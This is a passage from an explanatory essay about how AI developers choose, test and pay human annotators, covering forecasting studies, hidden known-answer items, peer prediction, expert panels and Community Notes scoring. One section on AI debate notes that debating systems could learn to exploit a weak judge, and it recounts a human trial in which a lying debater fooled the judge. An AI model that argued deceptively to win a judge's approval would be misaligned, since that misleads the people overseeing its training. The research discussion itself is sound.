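The project also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams that could share information and question one another's reasoning, and the teams were more accurate in all four years. This is better evidence that discussion helps than the replication projects provide, because they had no such comparison. Members of the elite teams were also more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

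Training taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. In the later tournament, forecasters who chose to take optional training were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than those who did not. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the researchers attributed most of this difference to the training, and less to better forecasters choosing to take it. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* highlights a study by Chang and colleagues in which the training took one hour. Since training can be this short, a developer should probably train applicants before testing them, so that she doesn't reject people who only needed the training.

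### Credentials and reasoning tests

Waiting nine months is impractical for most annotation work, so developers look for signs they can check sooner. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several of these signs using the data on independent volunteers. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that someone in the better half on a given sign is also in the more accurate half of forecasters, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Picking people at random would give 50%.

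| Sign | Correlation with forecasting accuracy | Chance of being in the more accurate half |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced degree | about 0 | 50% |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Reasoning tests, combined | 0.27 | 59% |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's on other questions | 0.60 | 70% |
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | 77% |

Credentials were little better as a guide to forecasting skill in other studies. In one study of medical research, doctors who worked on a clinical trial predicted its results slightly worse than outsiders did, although the difference could have been chance. Tetlock's earlier research found that the political experts whom officials and journalists consulted most were more overconfident. Önkal, Yates and colleagues (2003) had 40 professionals and 57 knowledgeable amateurs predict exchange rates. The professionals were usually more accurate, but many amateurs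 did better than many professionals.

Education may still matter despite these results. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that 57% of the project's volunteers had postgraduate training, and differences in education matter less in a group where most people are highly educated. On the chemistry and physics questions in GPQA, specialists did about twice as well as clever outsiders. A degree is a useful sign that someone knows the technical material, but a weak sign of how well she weighs evidence in general.

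Reasoning tests use puzzles, such as completing a series of numbers or answering a question whose obvious answer is wrong. They predict accuracy somewhat, and the two free tests predicted it as well as a set that included commercial ones. Questionnaires about how people think were less useful. Volunteers who described themselves as open to changing their minds were only slightly more accurate, and those who described themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate. Job applicants can also easily fake their answers to these questionnaires.

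In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, these tests helped predict who would do well when researchers had little information about people's past performance, but past performance became the better predictor as data on it accumulated. A developer could therefore use a reasoning test to choose which annotators to try out, then decide whom to keep based on their work.

### Screening tests

A screening test asks applicants to do a sample of the work. Mark Himmelstein led the development of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which combines real forecasting questions with tasks such as updating a probability in light of new evidence. The test takes an hour and, according to its developers, explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. People who scored in the top 20% were about as accurate as known superforecasters.

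Even so, a third of the superforecasters who took the test scored below the 75th percentile, so a developer who hired only the top quarter would have rejected them. A post in the newsletter Telling the Future, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. It adds that the forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve, and that an earlier version of the paper attributed only about 40% of the variation to the reasoning tasks alone.

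Someone who does well on this test may still be unable to judge the meditation study. Testing for that would require a screening test made of studies. Like OpenAI's early screening, such a test would be only as accurate as the people who wrote it. Applicants can also pass answers to one another. And because they know the job depends on the result, a screening test measures what they can do when they try, which may be better than what they do in the sixth week of the job.

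### Hidden items with known answers

A developer can check annotators during the work by mixing known-answer items among ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested this on 90 people recruited online. Each person picked the safer chatbot answer in nine pairs. Two pairs were known-answer items, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the basic payment. These two items looked like the rest for half the annotators, while for the other half each contained an instruction such as "select Response 2", a common way to catch people who aren't reading.

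Annotators who passed the disguised items were right on 92.2% of the other seven items, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised items separated careful annotators from careless ones by 11 points instead of 7. But with 45 people in each version and seven items per person, that four-point difference could easily be chance. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

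More importantly, it tested attention. The researchers wanted items whose answers were certain, so they chose the two pairs for which a reward model gave the preferred answer the highest probability, above 0.9999. This method will rarely select an item that tests skill. If most annotators prefer the warm, false answer about green mucus, a reward model trained on their labels will tend to score it higher too. The pair might then enter the test with the wrong answer marked as correct, and an annotator who knows better would lose her bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the final selection, which would catch this mistake if the experts know the facts.

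They also recommend using tens of known-answer items, or up to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a handful that are reused.

### How many items a test needs

A short set of known-answer items measures an annotator's accuracy imprecisely, even if the items are perfect. If an annotator is right 70% of the time and answers n items, her measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is about 20 percentage points for five items. If the pass mark is four out of five, 53% of annotators with a true accuracy of 70% will pass, and 26% of those with a true accuracy of 80% will fail.

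To tell whether an annotator is 80% accurate and not 70%, a developer needs about

(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 150 items

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance, in a two-sided test, of wrongly concluding that a 70% annotator's accuracy differs from 70%, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting that an 80% annotator's accuracy does. Comparing two such annotators with each other, instead of one with a fixed standard, takes about 290 items each if they answer different items.

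Choosing the best of many applicants also risks mistaking luck for skill. If 100 applicants who are all 70% accurate take a test of twenty items, three or four of them will score at least 90% by luck. A developer should therefore test the top scorers again on new items before paying them more.

Testing annotators can cost more than labelling. In Niwa and colleagues' project, one careful judgement took about three minutes and cost about $2.50, so testing an applicant on 150 items would take seven and a half hours and cost $375. If one applicant in ten is good enough (an invented figure), the developer would spend $3,750 to find each annotator, plus the cost of establishing the correct answers to the test items.

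A developer needs far fewer test items if they are well chosen. In the earlier example with misleading items, the skilled annotator was 10 points more accurate than ordinary annotators on straightforward items and 40 points more accurate on misleading ones. It takes more than 100 straightforward items to tell her apart from them, but only about a dozen misleading ones. The best items for testing skill are therefore the ones most people get wrong, and a developer can't get the correct answers to these from a majority vote or a reward model.

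### Expert checks and pay

Without known-answer items, a developer can have an expert relabel a sample of each annotator's work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how large the sample must be to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who labels some items at random. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the sample had to contain 100 to 500 items, even on optimistic assumptions. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to redo a large part of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

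The number is so large because many of the pairs are close calls. If careful annotators and the expert each choose answer A 60% of the time, a careful annotator will agree with the expert on 52% of such pairs, while someone who clicks at random will agree on 50%. If they each choose A 95% of the time, the careful annotator will agree on about 90%, and the random one still on 50%. Checking annotators therefore takes much less work on questions with a clear answer than on matters of taste.

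A developer can tie pay to the result of such checks, either through a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark or through pay that rises steadily with the score. Liu and colleagues compared the two mathematically. A fixed bonus is less effective than it looks, because an annotator who knows that the check is precise can reduce her effort until she only just passes. They measured how far each scheme falls short of the ideal in which the developer can see the annotator's effort directly. With a fixed bonus, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items checked. With steadily rising pay, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which no other scheme can improve on. Going from 25 to 100 checked items divides the shortfall by about 2.4 with a fixed bonus and by 4 with steadily rising pay.

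These results describe how the schemes behave as the number of checked items grows, so a fixed bonus may still be better for a short test. The model also assumes that annotators can label better by trying harder. That is true of the fact-checker on a Friday, but a bonus would not help a reader who has never learned to look for random assignment.

### Scoring annotators against one another

A cheaper method scores people by how close their answers are to everyone else's, which requires no answer key. In the forecasting data, these scores had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on other questions, nearly as high as for scores based on real outcomes. The method works there because the crowd's average forecast is usually better than most individuals' forecasts. But on misleading items the crowd is wrong, so the annotator who finds the victim survey gets the worst score, as she does under the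 Dawid-Skene method. Atanasov and Himmelstein also report that, in one study, such scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones.

Peer prediction tries to avoid this by asking a second question. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives her own answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. The method favours answers that are more common than people predicted.

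Suppose 100 annotators judge the crime claim. Seventy check only the police table, answer "true", and predict that 10% of the others will say "misleading". The other thirty find the footnote and answer "misleading". They know the footnote is easy to miss, but because they found it themselves, they make a higher prediction of 20%. The average prediction for "misleading" is 13%, but 30% of the annotators chose it. The average prediction for "true" is 87%, but only 70% chose it. The method therefore picks "misleading", although most annotators answered "true".

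Prelec's method scores each annotator by dividing the actual share who gave their answer by the average predicted share, then taking the logarithm. The average is geometric, which makes it slightly lower here than the ordinary average. Each annotator who answered "misleading" gets about 0.89, and each who answered "true" gets about −0.22. Annotators also earn points for accurately predicting the others' answers, so they have a reason to take the second question seriously. An annotator who often finds what others miss would have a high total over many items.

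The method fails if nobody finds the footnote, because then no answer is surprisingly common. It can also reward a shared false belief. Suppose the thirty instead answer "false" because they believe that the police invent their figures. They too know that most people disagree with them, and the majority underestimates their number, so their answer would also be surprisingly common. The calculation can't distinguish them from people who have read the footnote. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the method has improved accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, but that requires the minority to have better evidence, not just a different opinion.

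Annotators can predict other people's answers well enough for the predictions to be useful. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) asked 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans whether statements on subjects such as gun control counted as arguments, and then what they thought other participants had answered. The two parties differed less in their predictions than in their own judgements. Paying some participants for accurate predictions made no noteworthy difference. Less partisan predictions aren't necessarily more correct, since a mistake that both parties share would appear in them too.

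### Skill where nobody has the answers

Developers need skilled annotators for claims that nobody has investigated, but they can't use those claims as test items because they have no reliable answers to check against. The premise that developers can identify skilled people may therefore hold only for questions that already have reliable answers, where they don't need skilled annotators.

The usual reply is that she can select people on questions with known answers and employ them on questions without. This works only if the skill carries over, and some evidence suggests that it does. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, in Tetlock's research on political experts, calibration inside a person's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it, and calibration on short-range predictions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-range ones. For discrimination, the figures were 0.31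 and 0.44. Chance variation in the scores lowers these correlations, so the skill itself probably carries over better than they suggest. At the reported correlations, though, an expert in the better half on one kind of question would be in the better half on the other only about 60% to 68% of the time.

Tetlock's questions were all predictions about politics and economics, and annotation tasks can vary much more than that. The historians in Wineburg and McGrew's experiment were trained to judge documents, but that training did not carry over to judging websites. None of these studies tested whether people who are good at forecasting are also good at spotting a missing control group, though both involve weighing evidence.

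The test items should therefore be as close as possible to the real work. A developer can ask about things that will be settled later, such as whether a study will replicate, so that no judge has to supply the answer. She can plant a flaw in the description of a sound study, for example by changing it to say that participants chose their own treatment. Or she can pay for thorough investigations of a small sample of real claims. If a quarter of the claims are misleading, investigating about fifty would give her the dozen misleading ones she needs, and she could reuse the items for every applicant until the answers leaked.

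The third option still depends on the skill of the investigators, but they can spend days on each claim, which would take too long for the whole dataset. She can also check whether skill on the test carries over to later claims, by having some of the annotators' later claims investigated just as thoroughly and comparing annotators who passed the test with those who failed. This comparison is impossible for questions that nobody will be able to check for decades, including many about the long-range effects of AI. For those, she has to rely on the partial carry-over between short-range and long-range predictions that Tetlock found.

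## Which groups of people to recruit

The developer can use a test to pick out skilled individuals, but she first has to decide whom to invite and whose answers count as correct. Both decisions depend on the dataset's reference group, the kind of people whose judgement serves as its standard. She might choose fact-checkers, doctors, forecasters or a cross-section of the public.

The choice of group matters even with a good test. Suppose a test passes 80% of skilled applicants and 10% of unskilled ones (both figures are invented). If one applicant in ten is skilled, then out of 1,000 applicants, 80 skilled and 90 unskilled people pass, so about 47% of the new annotators have the skill. If one applicant in three is skilled, about 267 skilled and 67 unskilled people pass, and the share rises to 80%.

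### Whom researchers have proposed

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) contains an early proposal to look for unusually good judges. They would take part in debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn to win, so the method works only if honest arguments beat dishonest ones in front of that judge.

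Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves a judge's answers only if her ability is above some threshold. A judge above it can follow reasoning she could not have produced herself, and will set a bias aside once a debater points it out. If she is below it, the debaters learn to exploit her weaknesses and the answers get worse. Irving and Askell called this an intuition, and warned that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them.

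Irving and Askell hoped that someone could find, train or assemble "superjudges" who are good at judging arguments, by analogy with superforecasters. They did not specify a profession to recruit from. A developer could look for superjudges by comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or known experts. Irving and Askell did not claim that any of these filters works. They also left open whether a person who judges arguments well in one subject does so in another, though they thought this ability might carry over where specialist knowledge does not.

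No AI system in 2019 could hold such a debate, so they suggested experiments in which people play the debaters. Two specialists argue about a question in their field, one of them lying, and a layperson judges. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised this. For the next trial, the researchers let the judge ask questions. This was only one failure, but the set-up was at least partly at fault, and a better judge might have made the same mistake.

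Lukas Finnveden, who wrote the 2024 essay for Forethought, wants feedback on tasks such as forecasting and geopolitical strategy, where it is hard to find out who was right. He wants it from superforecasters, policy analysts and AI strategy researchers (who study how AI may develop and how governments and companies should respond).

How much a developer needs people to judge forecasts depends on how far ahead the forecasts look. For tomorrow's news, AI systems can write questions, answer them and check the answers the next day, which produces plenty of training data. For events one to twelve months away, there is less data, but still enough to learn which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. For anything more than a year away, Finnveden expects that developers will have no outcomes to train on and will have to rely on people's judgement of the forecasts. He suggests using results from the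 medium-range forecasts to guide that judgement. For example, if arguments from analogy work badly in medium-range forecasts, the people judging long-range forecasts should trust such arguments less.

This plan would give experts a better basis for their judgements than their own impressions. It assumes that what works for six-month forecasts also works for ten-year forecasts. Finnveden also offers no evidence that his three groups would judge long-range forecasts better than other people with the same guidance.

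Forum AI's *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* argues that developers need small networks of well-known academics, journalists and industry leaders for subjects like elections and teenagers' mental health. It contrasts a junior psychologist doing side work with a researcher who has studied adolescents for decades, but does not report any test of whether the researcher gives better labels. Forum AI has a commercial interest in the answer because it produces evaluations and training data with such well-known experts.

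Forum AI also says that such differences may not matter in technical subjects but mean everything in matters of judgement. The results for GPQA's science questions and for prominent political experts suggest roughly the opposite.

### What each group has shown

For each of eight groups, the table lists what experiments have found, what a developer who hired them would be assuming without evidence, and the likely direction of their errors.

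| Group | Shown to do well | Only presumed | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened crowdworkers | As a crowd, sorting older news stories almost as well as one fact-checker | Noticing what a source leaves out | Trusting a confident tone |
| Graduate students | Applying a detailed rubric after about a day's training | Judging studies without a rubric | Repeating the trainer's mistakes |
| Subject specialists | Answering technical questions in their own field | Accuracy outside the field, or about its future | Overconfidence |
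| Fact-checkers | Working out who is behind a source | Settling technical questions that no specialist has answered in print | Relying on what others have published |
| Systematic reviewers | Agreeing on ratings once they have instructions written for the subject | That the ratings they agree on are correct | The unwritten habits of their own team |
| Top forecasters | Giving probabilities for political and economic events up to about a year ahead | Long-range forecasts; judging studies and arguments | Expecting the future to resemble the past |
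| Policy analysts | Little direct evidence | Foreseeing what a policy would do | The outlook of their employer or party |
| Members of online communities that prize careful reasoning | Little direct evidence | Spotting weak arguments; stating honest probabilities | Views that the members already share |

Some of these entries rest on very little evidence. The entry about students comes mainly from an experiment with four physical therapy students. The biases in the last three rows are inferences from how people join and work in these groups. For example, superforecasters tend to start from past frequencies, which could mislead them about something without precedent.

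Online communities are attractive places to recruit because their members already do something like annotation for free. On forums such as LessWrong, people criticise one another's arguments at length and often attach probabilities to their claims. However, members of a forum are likely to share many errors, because people tend to join a forum when they like its style and some of its conclusions, and they influence one another for years before a developer recruits them. Recruiting more members would not remove these shared errors.

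Some dataset developers have taken labels directly from such sites. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets on argument quality, whose sources include ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users rate how persuasive they find each other's arguments. Such ratings are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they record whether an argument persuaded someone. A forum's ratings could serve as evidence about truth only if the forum rewarded its members for being right, as a forecasting tournament does.

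### What datasets record about their annotators

Dataset publishers often describe their annotators poorly, which makes it hard for a developer to learn from existing datasets which groups produce the best labels. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 1,603 papers in natural language processing, the study of software for handling human language. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 and contained 2,667 annotation tasks.

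| Information about the annotation | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90.4% |
| Their expertise | 86.5% |
| Whether the guidelines are available | 34.1% |
| Their proficiency in the language | 24.0% |
| Whether they had training | 18.7% |

The descriptions behind the first two figures are often vague. When two members of the research team read the same papers and sorted the annotators' expertise into categories such as "high" and "medium", they chose the same category for only 52% of tasks. The language model matched the team's final labels on 53%. Reporting has improved since 2018, but studies that used people to evaluate a model's output consistently gave less detail than studies that built a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so the figures for the whole field may be lower.

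Romberg and colleagues found 45 argument datasets that gave no information about the annotators' backgrounds. Where the creators did explain how they chose annotators, they most often used students or whoever was available (22 datasets), so convenience determined the reference group. Agreement with experts was the next most common criterion (18), followed by the annotators' own expertise (16).

### Experts, students and crowdworkers on the same arguments

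Romberg and colleagues compared groups on two sets of arguments that more than one group had rated. In the first set, three experts, a large group of students new to the subject and about a hundred crowdworkers had scored the same 304 online debate arguments from 1 (low quality) to 3 (high). Agreement on overall quality was 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among the students and 0.14 among the crowdworkers.

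This may not be a simple ranking by skill, although it looks like one. The experts had devised the criteria themselves, so one would expect them to apply the criteria similarly whether or not the criteria are good. They still agreed only moderately.

The students' average scores were further from the experts' than the crowdworkers' were, so students did not fall between the other two groups on this measure either. The crowdworkers' averages differed from the experts' by 0.43 points and followed the same general trend. The students' averages differed by 0.69 points, about a third of the whole scale, and had almost no relation to the experts'. By the experts' standard, a developer who hired students as a cheaper substitute for experts would have got worse ratings than one who hired crowdworkers.

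It isn't clear why, but the students may have read the criteria differently from the experts. If so, a written guide and a practice round might have brought the two groups closer. The groups were more alike on the second set, where experts and crowdworkers had both rated 538 arguments. Agreement was 0.25 among the experts, 0.17 among the crowdworkers and about 0.17 when the researchers pooled them.

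None of these figures measures accuracy, because there is no answer key for the quality of an argument. They do show that labels can differ greatly depending on whether experts provide them, so it isn't safe to assume that students' labels resemble experts' labels without checking.

### Doctors and fact-checkers on the same errors

Cecil and Freedman (2026) compare two skilled groups more directly in *Beyond Majority Vote*. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split each answer into short sections. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers read the answers first and marked sections that contained factual errors. A language model, GPT-5, checked the sections as well.

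The researchers then selected 834 sections, and in almost all of them these first readers had disagreed with one another or with the model. At least one general practitioner and at least one fact-checker reviewed each section. Both groups saw the comments from the people and the model that had reported an error. The fact-checkers also had to find published evidence for their verdict.

Doctors found errors in about 84% of the sections and fact-checkers in about 75%. Their verdicts matched on 73%. Since both groups found errors in most sections, they would have matched on about two thirds by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance is only 0.18.

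One might conclude that the profession of the reviewer matters a great deal. But the researchers also gave some sections to two doctors or to two fact-checkers:

| Reviewers | Sections | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors | 114 | 81% |
| Two fact-checkers | 203 | 67% |
| A doctor and a fact-checker | 834 | 73% |

A doctor and a fact-checker disagreed on 27% of sections, two fact-checkers on 33%, and two doctors on 19%. The doctors' agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they judged so many of their sections to be wrong that they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. The three samples contain different sections, so small differences between these rates mean little. Still, on items as disputed as these, getting a second opinion seems at least as important as choosing between the two professions.

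Fact-checkers initially said they needed to research 35% of sections, compared with 12% for doctors. When a doctor and a fact-checker disagreed, the doctor was the one who saw an error about twice as often. Cecil and Freedman suggest that doctors may notice clinical details that are hard to find in published sources, but also that the earlier comments may have influenced doctors more, since they did not have to look for evidence. The fact-checkers' verdicts were closer to the language model's than to the doctors', which is consistent with the model and the fact-checkers both relying on published sources.

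The first readers' results suggest that profession alone is a poor basis for choosing people. Individually, they caught only about a fifth of the errors that the reviewers later confirmed, whether doctors' or fact-checkers' judgements were used as the standard. The medical professionals among them caught fewer than the students or the AI researchers did. One possible reason is that the students and researchers had to name at least one source, while the professionals could rely on memory. The first readers also had somewhat narrower instructions about what counts as an error, which explains some of the errors they missed but probably not most of them.

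Medical training seems to help much less with reading a long, mostly correct answer than with checking one suspicious section. Specialists also missed errors when they labelled chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health for MedExpert, a separate dataset. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that the language model had flagged but the specialists had not, and confirmed an error in 51 of them. Some of these errors were trivial or outside the scope of the original project, such as how to classify a cheese. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after a test during pregnancy.

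The doctors who reviewed sections earned $130 an hour, while the part-time medical students and professionals among the first readers started at a little over $18. A developer could save money by asking cheaper annotators to find suspicious passages and give a source for each, then paying doctors to judge only those passages.

### Forecasters and specialists

Finnveden's list includes both forecasters and specialists, but the two can disagree sharply about the questions he cares about most. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject specialists estimated the chances of catastrophes such as human extinction by 2100, then spent months exchanging arguments. The specialists gave higher probabilities, especially for disasters caused by AI, and the discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

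A model trained on the superforecasters' judgements would give lower estimates of the risk of disaster than one trained on the specialists'. Neither group has a track record on such questions that would show which is more accurate. Superforecasters have proved their skill on events that resolve within about a year, but they may put too much weight on the fact that most predicted disasters have not happened. Specialists know the subject, but they may overestimate the danger, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it.

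In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its panel seemed to be underestimating AI progress. Expertise in AI evidently does not ensure accurate forecasts of how fast it will change. But this is not a reason to prefer superforecasters, because the finding does not show that they would have done better.

A developer should score both specialists and superforecasters on near-term questions that bear on the long-term one. If the specialists predict next year's AI systems better, she has some reason to trust them more about the next decade. She should also keep the two groups' forecasts separate. If specialists give an event a 10% chance and superforecasters give it 1%, perhaps nobody in either group believes the average of 5.5%, and training a model on it would hide the disagreement.

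### When choosing the judges chooses the answer

The forecasters' dispute has a factual answer, even if it arrives too late to be useful. On many contested questions, though, people disagree partly about values, and critics of expert annotation object that the developer determines the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a study in which Patton and colleagues asked students and members of the local community to label Twitter posts by vulnerable people in Chicago. The community members marked more posts as aggressive. Munir and colleagues say that the students underestimated aggression, which assumes that the community members' labels were correct. They also say that the community members labelled as they did because they wanted to protect their neighbours. Someone who assumed that the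 students' labels were correct could say that this made the community members overcautious.

The groups may differ both in what they think a post means and in how sure they think one should be before calling it aggressive. People who know the neighbourhood are more likely to recognise a threat in a post, and a developer could test for this local knowledge. How sure one should be depends on whether it is worse to miss a threat or to accuse someone wrongly, which a developer can't settle with a test.

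Even a filter that ignores annotators' opinions can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. They looked for annotators who contradicted themselves by giving similar requests scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore its alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same plan.

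The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average rating, and it also reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. A developer who did this as ordinary quality control could have made her chatbot noticeably stricter without intending to.

She also could not have predicted this from the annotators' backgrounds, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in their consistency. Balancing the panel by age or politics would therefore not have cancelled the effect of the filter.

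The stricter verdicts were not necessarily better. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, because a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. The filter would then favour people who rate almost everything as harmful over people who try to distinguish between requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models. Their finding supports a modest form of the objection, which is that rules about annotator quality are also decisions about the outcome on value-laden questions, and developers should check how those rules affect the verdicts.

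### Keeping the disagreement

Munir and colleagues want developers to record who disagreed and why, rather than reduce many labels to one. Romberg and colleagues make a similar proposal for arguments, which they think can have several valid assessments.

A single label discards information. If 55 of 100 annotators call a joke offensive, a majority vote gives the same result as if 95 had, though a chatbot should probably treat the two jokes differently. Majority voting can also be unfair, because a minority of 30% that consistently sees things differently has no influence on any item, however many items there are.

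High agreement in a dataset may also partly reflect the project's rules rather than the annotators' own judgements. According to Munir and colleagues, crowdworkers report that clients can refuse to pay for labels that depart from the instructions, so some give the answer they think the client wants. Romberg and colleagues found three argument datasets whose creators had excluded annotators for disagreeing with the others.

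These arguments are strong for taste and values, but much weaker for facts. If a developer recorded the belief that green mucus means a bacterial infection as one perspective among several, she would preserve a mistake. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack a reliable way to separate errors from valid differences. A developer can make some progress by asking about facts and values separately, and by checking whether people still disagree after seeing the best evidence.

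Keeping the disagreement in the dataset also postpones the decision about how the chatbot should answer when people disagree. The developer can have it describe the range of views, adapt to the user, or follow the majority. Each option is also a choice about values, but the developer at least makes it knowingly.

Only 24 of the 103 argument datasets include individual annotators' labels, and Romberg and colleagues consider 14 of those datasets useful for studying different perspectives. Storing the original labels costs almost nothing and lets later researchers combine them in other ways.

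### Mixed panels

A developer can partly answer the objection by recruiting people who disagree, as Allen and colleagues did by balancing their crowds between Democrats and Republicans. Finnveden similarly suggests that if organisations with different political affiliations each build AI systems meant to seek the truth, people can see whether the systems reach the same conclusions.

The developer still has to decide what proportion of the panel to recruit from each group. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another call a chatbot's answer politically biased. On a panel with equal numbers from each group, 55% would call it biased. If the first group makes up 30% of the population and the panel matches that, only 45% would, and the majority reverses. Equal numbers are appropriate if the aim is to treat the two sides alike, and proportional numbers if it is to find out what the public thinks.

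Developers also have to divide the same budget between recruiting skilled annotators and recruiting a representative panel. If a fifth of the population holds some view, a random panel of five people will include nobody who holds it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With twenty people, this falls to about 1%. Five annotators are too few to represent the public, however skilled they are, so a developer who needs both accuracy and representation will usually have to run two panels and ask them different questions.

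Mixing groups can also help with factual questions because people from different groups may share fewer errors. If five annotators from one profession make errors with a correlation of 0.4, they are worth about 1.9 independent annotators. If five people from different professions make errors with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 3.6. There was no sign of this benefit in the medical study, where doctors agreed no more with other doctors than with fact-checkers after correcting for chance. The benefit would be more likely where a profession teaches all its members the same mistaken rule.

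### Published reasons

If annotators publish their reasons, people who distrust the panel can check its verdicts. An annotator who marks the politician's crime claim as misleading can cite the police footnote about counting rules, and a supporter of the politician can read it. On a question of values, the reasons show which consideration decided the verdict, so readers who weigh it differently can see why they disagree with the annotator.

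Reading other people's reasons can also mislead people who are supposed to judge independently. In the medical study, each doctor first judged a section alone and then read the earlier comments. In about 22% of the first judgements, the doctor found no error. After reading the comments, doctors changed more than a third of these judgements to "error", although they usually called the error minor. Some had probably overlooked something. Others may have been persuaded by a wrong comment, a risk that Cecil and Freedman point out. It is therefore safer to collect verdicts before anyone sees the reasons, and to store both the first and revised verdicts.

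### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a stricter rule. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

The method estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

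rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average rating and i_u is how generously the user rates. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of a note's appeal that shared viewpoint doesn't explain. X uses this term, rather than a note's average rating, to decide which notes to show.

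Suppose 80 users have a viewpoint of +1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and all are equally generous. Note A is liked by 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 74 users in total. Note B is liked by 70% of each group, or 70 users, so a simple vote favours A. In the formula, viewpoint explains the gap between the groups on A, and the remainder corresponds to the midpoint of 90% and 10%, which is 50%. The midpoint for B is 70%, so B ranks higher, and the larger group gains no advantage from its size.

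A developer could treat annotators' labels in the same way, and accept a verdict on a contested claim only if it has support from both sides. This makes it hard for her to get the answer she wants by choosing the judges, since adding people from one camp barely changes the result. She also doesn't have to decide in advance which groups matter, because the camps are inferred from the ratings.

The rule has two weaknesses as a test of truth. First, it can let through an error that both camps share. People of every political view may believe that green mucus calls for antibiotics, and a note saying so could get high ratings from all of them. Second, it can block a correct verdict. If the politician's supporters reject any note that embarrasses her, the note about counting rules will never appear, however good the evidence is. The second problem is worst on the most polarised claims, which are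 the ones people most want a trustworthy panel to settle.

The developer could reduce both problems by applying the rule to skilled annotators instead of the public. She would first test people from opposed camps on questions with known answers, including some whose correct answers embarrass their own side, and then require agreement across camps among those who pass. These people should be less likely to share a popular error or to reject evidence out of loyalty. Such a panel would cost more than an ordinary one, and some camps may have few qualified people.

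Some claims would still divide the panel. Irving and Askell suggest an AI system should then recognise the disagreement and either choose an action that is reasonable on every view or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They argue that inaction is usually a safe fallback when a decision could be catastrophic. Inaction is less clearly safe when someone asks a chatbot about the crime claim the day before an election, because refusing to judge leaves the false impression in place.

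## How far a small set of skilled judgements can go in training

A developer who finds skilled annotators can still afford only a limited number of their labels. The last premise of the argument is that this small amount of data is enough to be useful. That depends on what each label costs and how many times the developer can use it.

### Price and supply

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists to produce training data, advertised hourly rates from $10 for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts in January 2026, and gave its average as $86, according to Fortune (2026). Later that year it gave its average as $111 and offered doctors $110 to $250, according to the Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. Simple labelling pays $12 to $25 an hour. Some specialist listings offer much more, such as the $400 for civil rights attorneys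 in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, but that is a maximum for one rare specialty.
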